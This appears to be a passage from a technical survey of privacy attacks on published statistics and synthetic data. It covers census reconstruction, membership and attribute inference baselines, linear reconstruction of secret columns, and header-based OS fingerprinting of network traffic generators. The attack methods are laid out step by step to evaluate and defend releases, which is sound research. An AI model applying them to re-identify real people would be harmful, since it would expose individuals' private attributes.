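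The low match rate of 46.5% was for exact ages, and agreement rises to 92% with grouped ages. This weakens Ruggles's argument that an investigator would give up on realising that most of the reconstructed data were wrong. An outsider can also work out from public tables which blocks have only one possible reconstruction. For those blocks, the outsider can be certain of the records in the Bureau's swapped file, but not of people's real responses. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, the two agree only 74% of the time.

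Abowd and colleagues largely concede the national comparison with the baseline. They tested two ways of guessing a person's race and ethnicity from the block's overall composition. The majority guess always picks the most common one. The proportional guess picks at random in proportion to the block's composition, so it picks White nine times in ten in a block that is 90% White. They then repeated the test for people who differ from the most common race and ethnicity on their block, are the only person of their sex and age group there, and live in a block with only one solution.

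| People and attacker's list | Precision of the attack | Majority guess | Proportional guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, marketing data | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone, census-quality data | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| People who stand out, marketing data | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| People who stand out, census-quality data | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

With the census-quality list, the attack's advantage over the majority guess is about 0.06 for the whole population. For people who stand out, its advantage over the proportional guess is 0.94. They barely affect the national average because they make up less than 1% of the people the attack linked.

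In the last two rows, the proportional guess is the fairer comparison, because the majority guess fails almost by definition for people who aren't in the majority. The 95% covers only people the attack linked. With the census-quality list, 3.36 million people met the definition, the attack linked 2.42 million of them, and it was right about 2.30 million, or 68% of the group. The analysis also used confidential responses to decide who belonged to the group. An outsider would have to identify the group from the rebuilt records, some of which are wrong because of swapping, so their precision could be lower.

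Even so, the gap is too large to attribute to chance. The critics were right that the headline figures of 52 million and 179 million were weak evidence of leakage, because guessing the most common value would have produced similar numbers. The later analysis does show leakage, but for a much smaller group.

Researchers disagree about how much harm that leak could do. Ruggles and Van Riper consider the census variables "not highly sensitive" and often easy to find in voter or property records. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, adds that there is no documented case of an outsider using decennial census data to reveal an identified person's responses. Abowd and colleagues reply that race and ethnicity were only an illustration. They suggest that an attack on more of the tables could expose same-sex marriages, adopted children or households that exceed the occupancy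 limit in their lease, though they didn't carry out such an attack.

They also tested possible defences on the 2010 data. Swapping half of all households still left precision at 78% for people who stand out. The 2020 method lowered it to 22%, close to the precision of proportional guessing. Suppressing risky figures under the 1980 rules would have removed up to 88% of the block-level tables that states use to draw voting districts.

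The US government has since rejected the 2020 approach. Desfontaines (2026), in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, quotes a Commerce Department order that forbids the Bureau to add noise to any statistical product. The order makes coarser categories the preferred alternative and allows suppression as a last resort. Wang (2026), in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, reported that the public might get fewer statistics as a result. By August 2026 Bureau officials had conceded that the ban would make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.

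### Four baselines

Abowd and colleagues count a correct guess as a leak only if the person's own record made it possible. They argue that disclosure control shouldn't try to prevent guesses like the one about Bob in Montana, because the purpose of publishing statistics is to let people draw conclusions about groups.

Other researchers use different comparisons, and each one implies a different idea of harm.

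| Baseline | What counts as harm | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Overall frequency: always guess the most common value | Anything the release reveals about a person, including general patterns | Treats ordinary statistics as leaks |
| A model fitted to other data | Whatever the release adds to what the attacker could already predict | Depends on how much other data the attacker has |
| People left out of the training set | More accurate guesses about members than about similar non-members | Needs similar non-members, and averages over people |
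| The same release made without the target | More accurate guesses about a person because of that person's own record | Needs a new release for every person tested |

The result for the man in the Alabama block depends heavily on the choice of baseline. An attacker who guessed the most common answer nationally, non-Hispanic White, would be right about him by luck, and the tables would seem to add nothing. An attacker who looked at his 15 neighbours would find that 12 were Black and would probably guess wrong. If the Bureau had left him out of the tables, they would contain no man aged 67 to 69 for the attacker to link to him, so against that baseline the correct guess is entirely due to his own record.

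A model fitted to other data could fall anywhere between these results. If it used only his address, it would probably make the same mistake as the attacker who looked at his neighbours. If it also used his surname, it might predict his race correctly, which would shrink the measured leak.

Comparing members with non-members doesn't work for a census, which is meant to include everyone. It suits a model trained on a sample, where researchers can set some people's records aside. In a 2014 study of a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, Fredrikson and colleagues reported that their attack did 22% better than guessing from overall frequency. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, point out that the attack did only 3% better on patients in the training set than on patients outside it, so most of the apparent leak was ordinary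 prediction.

Repeating the release without the target's data is the most direct test of what a person risks by taking part, but it also takes the most work. The Census Bureau would have had to remove one person, redo the swapping, the tables and the attack, and then repeat this for many other people. Abowd and colleagues judged this impractical and used the majority and proportional guesses instead.

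### Imputation and leakage

Statisticians have long used imputation to fill in missing values. If a survey respondent leaves out her income, a model can estimate it from her age, job and address. An attacker can infer a sensitive attribute the same way, without access to the model under attack. Leakage, in the strict sense, is what the attacker learns about people because their records were in the training data.

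In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) tested how much of the reported attribute inference was really imputation. They studied classifiers rather than generators, using two large datasets, one from the US census and one from Texas hospitals.

The black-box attacks they tested include the one by Yeom and colleagues described earlier, which tries every possible value and runs a membership attack on each completed record. A later attack by Mehnaz and colleagues also tries every value, but compares the model's predictions and its confidence in them. Jayaraman and Evans added their own attack, which multiplies the model's confidence by the probability that imputation gives each value. The table shows how often each method was right.

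| Method | Gender, census | Race, census | Gender, hospitals | Ethnicity, hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation without the model | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Yeom and colleagues | 57% | 65% | 57% | 58% |
| Mehnaz and colleagues | 63% | 6% | 59% | 60% |
| Model confidence times imputation | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

In three of the four columns, both earlier attacks did worse than always guessing the most common value. The combined attack did best, but it beat imputation by only one to five percentage points. Jayaraman and Evans concluded that most of its success came from imputation, and that black-box attacks rarely reveal anything that an attacker couldn't learn without the model.

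However, average accuracy can hide an attack that works well on a few people, as it did for membership inference. Jayaraman and Evans therefore also ranked the candidates with each method and counted how many of the top 100 were Hispanic. Their new white-box attack uses access to the model's internals to find the neurons whose activity is most closely related to the sensitive value.

The results depended on how much data the attacker already had. With 5,000 records from the same population, imputation was correct for about 62% of its top candidates, the best black-box attack for about 60%, and the white-box attack for about 64%. These differences are within the margin of error. With only 50 records, imputation fell to 24% and the black-box attack to 33%, while the white-box attack was still correct for about 50%.

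An attacker with little data therefore gained a great deal from access to the model. The model mostly supplied knowledge about the population, such as which other characteristics tend to go with Hispanic ethnicity. Because the attacks work about equally well on people inside and outside the training set, a comparison with non-members would show almost no leak, even though the attacker learned much more than they could have imputed without the model. For the same reason, neither training with differential privacy nor removing the most vulnerable records stopped the white-box attack.

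### Measuring precision and coverage together

Francis and Wagner argue that earlier measures are also flawed because they require the attacker to guess about everyone. A real attacker can pick out only the few people for whom the evidence is strong. They cite an attack on Netflix data that identified only two of 50 targets with high confidence, and one on data from online courses that did so for three of 135. Either attack might look harmless if its results were averaged over all the targets.

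Their method records two numbers, precision and recall. Recall here means coverage, the share of targets about whom the attacker makes a guess. (Abowd's declaration uses the word for the share of people correctly identified.) The procedure for each target is:

1. Run the attack on the release. It produces a guess and, if possible, a score for how confident it is.
2. Remove the target's record from the original data.
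3. Train an ordinary prediction model on the remaining original records, and have it guess the same attribute with a confidence score of its own.
4. After testing enough targets, keep only the guesses above a confidence threshold, and calculate precision and coverage for both methods. Repeat this with different thresholds.

A high threshold usually gives better precision but covers fewer people. The attack and the baseline may cover different shares of the targets, so their precision isn't directly comparable. Francis and Wagner combine precision and coverage into a single score, the Precision Recall Coefficient, and compare the attack's score with the baseline's.

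The baseline in steps 2 and 3 approximates a release made without the target, but it takes less work because the data doesn't have to be anonymised again. It is also harder to beat, because anonymisation usually makes data less accurate, so a model trained on the original records should predict better than one trained on an anonymised copy. The auditor may use any prediction method and should choose the best one, because a weak baseline makes an ordinary statistical pattern look like a leak.

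They tested this on moderately anonymised datasets, using an attack that finds the released row most similar to the target. In more than 25% of the tests, their measure correctly detected a risk that the older approach missed. A stronger baseline can only make an attack look less dangerous, so the extra detections presumably come from taking coverage into account.

Combining precision and coverage into a single score requires deciding how much weight to give each. The score hides that decision, much as average accuracy hid the difference between attacks A and B, so an auditor should report precision and coverage as well as the score.

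### Harm to people outside the data

Francis and Wagner's baseline assumes an attacker who has every original record except the target's, and who therefore already knows every pattern in the population. They say they aren't trying to model a real attacker. Their measure isolates the risk a person faces from being in the data, but it doesn't count what an attacker who starts out knowing very little could learn from the release.

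Graham Cormode, whom Jayaraman and Evans cite, regards this as a real privacy risk. If a model lets someone guess a person's private characteristics more accurately, that person is worse off whether or not their record was used. Jayaraman and Evans point out that dismissing such inferences as "science", as researchers often do, is justified only if the attacker already knows the population's patterns. The attacker with 50 records did not know them, and access to the model roughly doubled the chance of a correct guess for the people at the top of that attacker's list. It would have done so even for people who had never been to a Texas hospital.

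The opposing argument is that any useful model allows attribute inferences, which is why Shokri and colleagues focused on membership. Francis and Wagner warn that setting the baseline too low could keep harmless and valuable data from the public.

These positions fit different decisions. A patient deciding whether to let a hospital use her record needs to know what changes if she agrees, so her baseline should leave her record out. If an insurer could make the same guess without her record, refusing does not protect her from it. The hospital, which is deciding whether to publish, is responsible for everything the release makes possible, including guesses about people it has never treated. It should therefore compare what outsiders could predict using the release with what they can already predict. If the release adds too much, differential privacy for each patient won't fix that, and the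 hospital will have to publish less detail about the sensitive pattern or restrict who can use the data.

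## Recovering hidden attributes from synthetic tables

The Census Bureau could rebuild its 2010 records because it had published so many exact counts. Anyone can get counts from a synthetic table by tallying its rows, and a good generator keeps them close to the real ones. An attacker can use these counts much as the Bureau did, or can train an ordinary prediction model on the synthetic rows and apply it to a real person. Several research teams have tried these approaches, and some also ran membership attacks on the same releases, so their results show whether membership and attribute leaks occur together.

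### Outliers and ordinary patients

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, tested membership inference on Texas hospital records and on Adult, a standard extract of US census data. They chose ten targets from each dataset: five people at random and five outliers, who had a rare category or an extreme value in some column. They trained generators on 1,000 records, with or without the target's record, and gave the attacker 1,000 synthetic records.

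The attacker trained shadow models with and without the target, then trained a classifier to tell their outputs apart. Comparing whole tables is hard, so the classifier used each table's basic statistics, the frequency of each value, or the correlations between columns.

The five randomly chosen people in each dataset were almost perfectly safe. In the Texas data, however, the attacker's advantage exceeded 0.2 against four of the five outliers when the classifier used basic statistics. For one outlier, the advantage was above 0.995 against CTGAN, a neural network that generates tables.

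A person is detectable only if her record changes a summary that the generator preserves and the attacker checks. A typical patient adds one to a count that is already large, while a patient with a unique diagnosis can add a new category. It was hard to predict which outliers would be at risk. For example, one generator draws every column independently, so it shouldn't reproduce correlations. On the Adult data, the attacker's greatest advantage against this generator was 0.36 with basic statistics but more than 0.68 with correlations, and the person most at risk was different in each case.

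Differential privacy didn't help at first. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker's advantage should in theory be at most about 0.11, but it was above 0.9 for two Texas outliers. Stadler and colleagues found that the software took the range of each numerical column and the list of possible categories directly from the raw data, so an extreme value affected the output without passing through the private algorithm. After they fixed this, the advantage was within the limit for most of the outliers.

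They then tried attribute inference on the five Texas outliers. The attacker trained a prediction model on the synthetic data and guessed a patient's race or length of stay. The attacker's advantage was the difference in success between releases made with the patient and releases made without her. For length of stay, this advantage almost disappeared when the generator was a Bayesian network, which models each column from a few others. Yet the membership attack on the same generator had an advantage of 0.57 against one of these patients. For race, even the raw data gave the attacker little advantage against the patient they examined in detail, so the synthetic data offered little extra protection.

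So membership inference was the more sensitive test for these patients. But a prediction model mostly learns general patterns, so it may miss what a release reveals about one person.

### Solving for a secret column

*A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher, 2023) presents an attack that tries to recover individual values directly. The attack adapts a 2003 result by Dinur and Nissim, who proved that answering too many counting questions too accurately lets an attacker reconstruct most of a dataset.

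The attacker knows every column except one for everyone in the training table. Suppose a hospital trains a generator on just four patients, and the attacker wants to know who is diabetic:

| Patient | Sex | Age | Smoker | Diabetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Woman | Over 60 | Yes | $a$ |
| Beth | Woman | Under 60 | No | $b$ |
| Carl | Man | Over 60 | No | $c$ |
| Dev | Man | Under 60 | Yes | $d$ |

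Each unknown is 1 for a diabetic and 0 otherwise. The hospital releases thousands of artificial patients, among whom 55% of the women, 45% of the over-60s, 50% of the smokers and 5% of the men are diabetic. The attacker knows that each of these groups contains two real patients, and so doubles each share to estimate the number of real diabetics:

$$a + b = 1.1 \qquad a + c = 0.9 \qquad a + d = 1.0 \qquad c + d = 0.1$$

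Adding the first three equations gives $3a + b + c + d = 3.0$. Adding the first and the last gives $a + b + c + d = 1.2$. Subtracting the second sum from the first leaves $2a = 1.8$, so $a = 0.9$. The other values follow: $b = 0.2$, $c = 0$ and $d = 0.1$. Rounding these values correctly identifies Ana as diabetic and the others as not diabetic, even though three of the four estimates were off by 0.1.

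The full attack works the same way on a larger scale:

1. Define groups by two known columns, such as people who are married and employed.
2. In the synthetic table, find the share of each group that has the secret attribute.
3. Multiply that share by the number of real people in the group, which the attacker knows.
4. Treat each result as an equation in the real people's secret values.
5. Find the values that fit all the equations best, and round the target's value to 0 or 1.

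With thousands of noisy equations, no solution fits perfectly. A solver therefore looks for the values $t_i$ that minimise the total error

$$\sum_j \Big|\, r_j - \sum_{i \in G_j} t_i \,\Big| \qquad \text{with } 0 \le t_i \le 1$$

where $G_j$ is a group and $r_j$ is the estimated number of people in it who have the attribute. For a table of 1,000 people, there were about 5,000 equations. Groups defined by a single column, as in the hospital example, gave only about 100, which is far too few for 1,000 unknowns, and that version of the attack failed.

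### Ordinary records at risk

Annamalai and colleagues ran 500 trials on each of two datasets. In each trial, they picked a random record whose known columns were unique and set its secret value by coin toss before training the generator, so the baseline was 50%. One dataset was a census survey of Californians, with sex as the secret. The other contained San Francisco fire department responses, so its records describe emergency calls rather than people.

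The attack did best against RAP, a generator that adjusts its synthetic records until their counts match those in the real data. The attack's accuracy depended heavily on how many synthetic records the attacker had, although the training table always contained 1,000 records.

| Synthetic records released | Census survey | Fire department |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| 1,000 | 72.2% | 73.0% |
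| 1,000,000 | 87.4% | 94.8% |

A larger sample reduces the random error in the counts, so an audit of a small sample can miss a risk that appears when the data owner releases a larger one.

RAP is close to a worst case because Annamalai and colleagues set it to match all counts over three columns, which the attack uses. The attack also worked against a Bayesian network, with an AUC above 0.75 on both datasets. It did no better than chance against CTGAN, but CTGAN's data was much less useful. On the census survey, CTGAN's counts were wrong by 66% on average, compared with 1% for RAP.

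This attack worked on arbitrary records as well as outliers, unlike the earlier membership attack. The attacker combines many counts that include the same person, so no single count has to change noticeably when that person's value changes. But the attacker also knows all but one of the columns for the entire training table, which is far more than the earlier attacker knew. Annamalai and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that statistical agencies sometimes release part of a dataset as real records and another part as synthetic data.

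On RAP, the linear attack beat two older attacks when the release was very large, but an older attack did better with 1,000 or 10,000 synthetic records.

Differential privacy stopped the attack but made the synthetic data less accurate. On the census survey, a private version of RAP with $\varepsilon = 10$ reduced the attack's accuracy to 49.0% and raised the average error in the counts from 1% to 37%. With $\varepsilon = 100$, the error was 15%, and private RAP balanced protection and usefulness better than any of the generators without differential privacy. It achieved this better balance only on the census survey, and the formal guarantee at $\varepsilon = 100$ is practically meaningless.

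### The NIST contest and the 2026 comparison

*NIST's Collaborative Research Cycle*, by Task, Streat and colleagues, describes a project that has collected and compared methods for protecting tables since February 2023. As part of the project, NIST held a public contest in 2025 to attack privacy technologies, including synthetic data. The winners, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, then compared 14 attacks on 13 release methods in *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (2026).

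The attacker has the released table and a few facts about someone in the training data, and must fill in all the other columns. In the main experiment, which uses the Adult data, the attacker knows each person's age, sex, race, native country, education and marital status. The attacker has no other real records and doesn't know how the data owner produced the released table.

The contest's scoring gives more credit for correctly guessing rare values. If 90 of 100 patients are not diabetic and 10 are, each correct "no" earns 100/90 points and each correct "yes" earns 10. Always answering "no" earns 100 of the 200 available points, or 50%. In general, always guessing the most common value scores 100% divided by the number of possible values, however unbalanced the column is.

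Two of the release methods edit real records instead of generating new ones. Cell suppression deletes people with rare combinations of known values and leaves everyone else unchanged. Rank swapping exchanges similar values between records. The other methods are generators, including Synthpop, which models one column after another; TabDDPM, a diffusion model that turns random noise into records; and MST, which builds records from noisy counts to provide differential privacy.

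The simplest attacks are supervised predictors that use the released table as training data to predict each hidden column from the known ones. TabPFN does the same with a network pretrained to make predictions from small tables. Golob and colleagues also devised CoBP-RA, which starts with predictions for each hidden column and adjusts them to fit together. If the likeliest job and the likeliest income rarely occur together among similar synthetic people, CoBP-RA lowers the probability of that pair. The table gives average scores for the hidden columns, with 10,000 training records.

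| Method | Rank swapping | Cell suppression | Synthpop | TabDDPM | MST, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| Copying the release row by row | 49.3 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 25.5 | 55.7 | 26.9 | 39.3 | 15.4 |
| Naive Bayes | 22.2 | 46.3 | 31.1 | 31.5 | 15.5 |
| Random forest | 25.7 | 52.3 | 28.8 | 38.9 | 16.0 |
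| TabPFN | 23.0 | 46.3 | 27.6 | 34.7 | 15.5 |
| CoBP-RA | 26.7 | 53.1 | 30.7 | 40.4 | 16.1 |

Copying assigns the first released row to the first person, the second to the second, and so on, so it isn't a real attack. It scores well on rank swapping only because that method leaves most columns untouched. Similarly, nearest neighbours scores best on cell suppression because the target's own record is often still in the release, so the attacker can look it up.

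CoBP-RA had the best average score across all the releases in this experiment, 28.2, but a random forest, a standard prediction method, averaged 26.5. The choice of release made a much larger difference, with the random forest's score ranging from 16.0 to 52.3. TabPFN matched or beat the random forest on some releases trained on 1,000 records, but fell behind on those trained on 10,000.

Golob and colleagues also tested the linear attack on columns with two values, where it scored below a random forest in six of eight tests. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier results. Annamalai and colleagues had randomised the secret, which made general patterns useless, and their attack came out ahead only with very large releases. Golob and colleagues used real secrets, so a random forest could exploit ordinary correlations.

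Weakening differential privacy raised reconstruction scores only up to a point. For MST, the random forest's score rose from 16.0 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to 24.1 at $\varepsilon = 10$, but only to 25.4 at $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$. Five other differentially private generators showed a similar pattern. Golob and colleagues attribute this to the limited structure that each generator can represent. Once a generator has reproduced that structure, reducing the noise further reveals little more to an attacker. They note that this plateau is an empirical finding for these generators and datasets, not a guarantee.

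### Separating leakage from imputation

These scores include imputation, so Golob and colleagues ran the same attacks on people held out of training. They used 1,000 training records, and the attacker guessed whether a person had a high income, given every other column.

| Release | Score for members | Score for non-members | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| TabDDPM | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
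| Rank swapping | 81.4 | 68.3 | 13.1 |
| Synthpop | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| MST, $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$ | 59.9 | 58.9 | 1.0 |
| CTGAN | 51.2 | 50.7 | 0.5 |

Only the first three gaps are statistically significant. Synthpop and TabDDPM reveal similar amounts about people outside the training data, but TabDDPM reveals much more about the people it trained on. Most of Synthpop's score comes from imputation.

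A larger training table reduced the privacy risk from TabDDPM but increased it for cell suppression. In US health survey data, increasing the table from 1,000 to 100,000 people lowered the random forest's score on TabDDPM from 75.1 to 47.7, presumably because the model memorised less about each person. The score on cell suppression rose from 58.6 to 87.1 because fewer people had combinations of values rare enough for the method to delete.

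The gap is an average, so a few people can be much more exposed than it indicates. With TabDDPM's output for the Adult data, the random forest reconstructed the most unusual 10% of people 3.4 times as well as everyone else. Native Americans, who make up 1.1% of the data, had an average reconstruction score seven times that of White people. Cell suppression reversed this difference because it deleted many of the Native Americans' records. With MST, every racial group's score stayed within a factor of 1.5 of the average.

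### Artificial patients made from neighbours

Some generators start with one real patient, find others who resemble her, and combine their values, rather than learning a model of the whole table. *Neighborhood Watch* (Lautraite, Allard and colleagues, 2026) attacks three methods of this kind. In SMOTE, the artificial patient lies at a random point between the real patient and one of her neighbours. If the real patient is 60 and the neighbour is 70, the artificial patient might be 63, with every other numerical value also 30% of the way from the patient's to the neighbour's. Avatar takes a weighted average of several neighbours, and Simulant takes different columns from different neighbours and adds noise.

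Hospitals and companies use Avatar, and researchers have used it to publish data on multiple sclerosis patients. Lautraite and colleagues tested the methods on 449 breast tumour records, data from 2,139 HIV patients and 20,640 Californian housing records, usually with ten neighbours.

Their membership attack used a classifier, trained on the output of 50 shadow generators, to combine the scores of several existing attacks. For attribute inference, they hid one column at a time and predicted it from the most similar synthetic records. They made the same prediction from real records that had not gone into the release. The last three columns of the table show how often the synthetic data gave the better prediction.

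| Method | Members found at 10% false positives | Tumour columns | HIV columns | Housing columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | about 50–70% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Avatar | about 50–70% | 100% | 88% | 78% |
| Simulant | about 20% on the two medical datasets | 70% | 28% | 0% |

Simulant appears to be the safest of the three under both attacks. On the HIV data, however, the membership attack found members at about twice the rate of guessing, while the synthetic data improved predictions for only 28% of the columns.

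The attribute test has a demanding baseline because it compares the synthetic data with real records from the same population. But its score measures only how many columns the synthetic data helps to predict, not how much it helps, so a tiny improvement on every column would score 100%, while a serious leak in one column would barely raise the score. The membership result also has a weakness, because its false positive rate of 10% is a hundred times the rate in the LiRA results.

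Lautraite and colleagues also rebuilt complete records from Avatar when it combined only two neighbours, the setting used for the published multiple sclerosis data. Every artificial patient then lies on a line between two real ones. If two artificial patients are very close together, they probably lie on the same line, so the attacker can draw it through them. A point where several such lines cross is probably a real patient. After filtering, the attack recovered 122 of the 449 tumour records, and 80% of the records it produced were correct. On the HIV data, it recovered only ten records, and 4.5% of those it produced were correct.

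### Whether membership and attribute attacks agree

Golob and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of the two attacks. In one of their membership attacks, they measured how close a record was to the nearest synthetic record, relative to its distance from the nearest training record. In another, they tried to reconstruct the record's hidden columns and treated success as a sign of membership, much like the method of Yeom and colleagues. The table shows the results for the Adult data. The first two columns of figures are AUCs, for which guessing gives 0.5, and the last is the random forest's reconstruction score.

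| Release | Membership, from distance | Membership, from reconstruction | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression and rank swapping | 0.87–0.97 | 0.57–0.65 | 25.7–52.3 |
| TabDDPM | 0.80 | 0.62 | 38.9 |
| MST, $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.49–0.50 | 22.1–25.4 |

The two membership attacks identify broadly the same releases as risky. The reconstruction scores match these results less closely, partly because they include imputation. The random forest's reconstruction scores were nearly the same for rank swapping (25.7) and MST with $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$ (25.4), although the distance attack easily recognised members in the rank-swapped release and failed completely on the MST release.

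The attacks' results matched less closely for individuals. Of TabDDPM's 10,000 training records, 3,269 ranked in the top half for one attack and the bottom half for the other when a distance-based attack was compared with the reconstruction-based one. If the two rankings were unrelated, about 5,000 records would be split this way. The people flagged only by the distance attack were mostly typical, but had rare hidden values and a near copy in the release. Those flagged only by the reconstruction attack were more often unusual people without an exact copy. Running both attacks therefore finds people whom one alone would miss.

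Both attacks are membership tests, so this doesn't show that membership inference in general misses these people. *MIA-EPT* (2025) describes another test, which links membership inference to attribute inference. It trains models on the synthetic data to predict each attribute, then uses their errors on a candidate record to judge whether the record was in the training set. The test found many members at low false positive rates.

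There is little evidence that a synthetic table can resist a strong membership attack and still leak its members' attributes. The results for MST don't establish this. Although the reconstruction attack scores more than twice as high as guessing the most common value, it works about equally well on non-members. The distance attack does no better than chance, but it was too weak to show that MST hides membership. According to Golob and colleagues, an earlier study by their team found that membership attacks on MST kept improving up to $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$.

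Yavo, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data*, report a similar result for a filter that replaces synthetic records too close to real ones. The filter improved distance-based privacy scores but left the success of attribute inference largely unchanged. Distance scores are also not a strong test of whether a record was in the training data.

The linear attack provides the best evidence that attributes of ordinary people can leak, but Annamalai and colleagues didn't run a membership attack on the same releases. Their attacker had a list of everyone in the training table, so testing whether Ana was in it would have been pointless. In a comparable membership test, the attacker would have to determine whether the table contained her complete row with diabetes or without it. An attacker with the same knowledge could use the linear attack to do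 this and would be right just as often. The result therefore doesn't contradict the upper bound, although a membership attacker who knew less might have found nothing.

In two of the studies, membership inference revealed more than attribute inference. Stadler and colleagues detected a patient's presence in the training data but learned almost nothing about her length of stay. The pattern was the same, but weaker, in Simulant's HIV data. Both results also fit the upper bound.

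A direct test would give two attackers the same large RAP release and the same partial records. One would guess the hidden values, and the other would try to tell complete training rows from altered ones, using the strongest available membership attacks as well as the linear one. If the standard membership attacks failed while the linear attack succeeded, auditors would know that their usual tools miss this leak.

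## Testing four network traffic generators for leaked identifiers, properties and topology

The studies of synthetic tables produced no clear example of a release that withstands a strong membership attack and still leaks its members' attributes. Tran and colleagues report what looks like a similar case in network traffic, where generators trained on some datasets that seem safe from membership inference still reproduce real network addresses. They ran membership and extraction attacks, and also measured how much synthetic traffic reveals about three things network operators want to hide: the addresses on a network, the header values that help identify its machines, and the map of which machines communicate.

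The tests provide strong evidence that the generators copy addresses, but weak evidence that any dataset resists membership inference, because the members and non-members were different types of traffic.

### How packet headers reveal an operating system or device

Computers exchange data in packets, and each packet begins with headers that tell other machines how to handle it. The Ethernet header contains hardware (MAC) addresses, which identify machines on the local network. The IP header contains internet addresses, and the TCP header contains information used to manage the connection. Ordinary web encryption hides the content of a packet but leaves these headers readable.

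Network standards leave some header values up to whoever writes the operating system. Time to live is a counter that each router lowers by one, so that lost packets eventually disappear. Window size is the amount of data that a machine is ready to receive. Different systems start with different values, and Pérez-Jove, Munteanu and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Tabular Transformer Architectures for Operating System Fingerprinting*, give some examples:

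| Operating system | Time to live at the start | Window size |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 10 | 128 | 8,192 |
| Ubuntu | 64 | 29,200 |
| Android 6 | 64 | 65,535 |
| Mac OS X 10.12 | 64 | 65,535 |
| iOS 10.3 | 64 | 65,535 |

Suppose someone records a packet from the hospital with a time to live of 116 and a window size of 8,192. The time to live probably started at 128 and the packet crossed 12 routers, so the sender is likely a Windows 10 machine. The sender of a packet with a starting value of 64 and a window size of 65,535 is harder to identify, because it could be an Android phone, a Mac or an iPhone.

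An observer can identify a machine's operating system more precisely by combining more traffic fields. *OS Fingerprinting* (Anderson and McGrew, 2017) measured this effect on a company network with about 3,000 active machines. Without any traffic, the observer's uncertainty about a machine's operating system was about 2.4 bits, equivalent to five equally likely systems. The TCP and IP headers of one connection lowered this to 1.4 bits, or fewer than three systems. Combining an hour of these headers with the unencrypted opening messages of encrypted connections and the description that a browser sends of itself lowered it to 0.13 bits. The observer could then tell apart minor versions such as OS X 10.12.3 and 10.12.4 with 97.5% accuracy. An attacker who knows the exact version also knows which security flaws may still be open.

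None of the generators Tran and colleagues tested produces the opening messages or browser descriptions, so the figure for TCP and IP headers better indicates what the generators' output could reveal.

Headers can also identify devices. In *Robust Lightweight IoT Device Fingerprinting Under Network Traffic Anomalies*, Taheri and Sengupta (2026) converted packet headers from 22 internet-connected devices into short codes, giving similar headers similar codes. Standard classifiers recognised the device about 97% of the time from a single packet and more than 99% from 20 consecutive packets. When they altered header fields and inserted fake packets, single-packet accuracy stayed above 96%. An attack this robust might also work despite some of the errors that a generator makes.

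This high accuracy may come partly from the devices' addresses rather than from how the devices behave. Kostas and Kostas (2026), in *IoT Device Identification with Machine Learning*, warn that a classifier given raw headers may memorise each device's address. Removing the address fields isn't enough, because the header checksum is calculated partly from the addresses. Taheri and Sengupta don't describe removing the address fields or the checksum.

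Kostas and Kostas also distinguish between recognising a device's model and recognising a particular unit. Packet headers are often enough to identify the model, but telling two identical units apart usually requires patterns from whole flows. The hospital's synthetic headers could therefore reveal which model of infusion pump it uses without revealing which of its 40 pumps sent a packet.

### Four generators and five datasets

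The four generators represent traffic in different ways, which limits the attacks that are possible against each.

| Generator | Type of model | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| NetShare | Generative adversarial network, in which one network generates data and another tries to spot the fakes | A table of flow statistics and selected header fields, including internet addresses |
| NetDiffusion | Diffusion model for images | IP and transport headers of up to 1,024 packets, drawn as an image of bits, without internet addresses |
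| TrafficLLM | Transformer, based on the language model GPT-2 | Headers of the first packet only, as hexadecimal digits |
| NetSSM | State-space model, which updates a hidden state as it reads a sequence | Headers of every packet in a recording, byte by byte |

Of the five datasets, IoT contains traffic from internet-connected devices, Service Recognition and VNAT cover services such as streaming, video calls and social media, and USTC and CIC come from attack scenarios. Tran and colleagues cut the original recordings into pieces of up to 2,000 packets, which gave between 480 and 1,103 recordings per dataset. Each recording has a label for its type of traffic, such as "Netflix", and each dataset has between eight and 19 labels.

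Most of the results come from conditions intended to be hard for the attacker, who sees only outputs and signals computed from them. To limit overfitting, all the generators except NetDiffusion went through their training data only once.

The membership attack used a classifier with a single input for each recording. For NetSSM and TrafficLLM, this was the perplexity of the recording's first packet, and for NetDiffusion it was the image reconstruction error. The true positive rate reached 0.88 at a false positive rate of 1%. NetSSM was the most vulnerable generator and NetDiffusion the least. Tran and colleagues didn't run the attack on NetShare.

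A rate of 0.88 is suspiciously high for such a simple attack on generators trained on each recording only once. It is about ten times LiRA's rate on images, although LiRA's rate was measured under a stricter limit on false positives.

### Copied packets and addresses

Tran and colleagues count a synthetic sequence as extracted if it contains at least ten consecutive tokens that also occur in the training data. The attacker prompts NetSSM and TrafficLLM with only a traffic label, yet the extraction rate was at least 0.4 for both generators on every dataset except CIC and exceeded 0.8 in some cases. The rate for NetDiffusion was zero.

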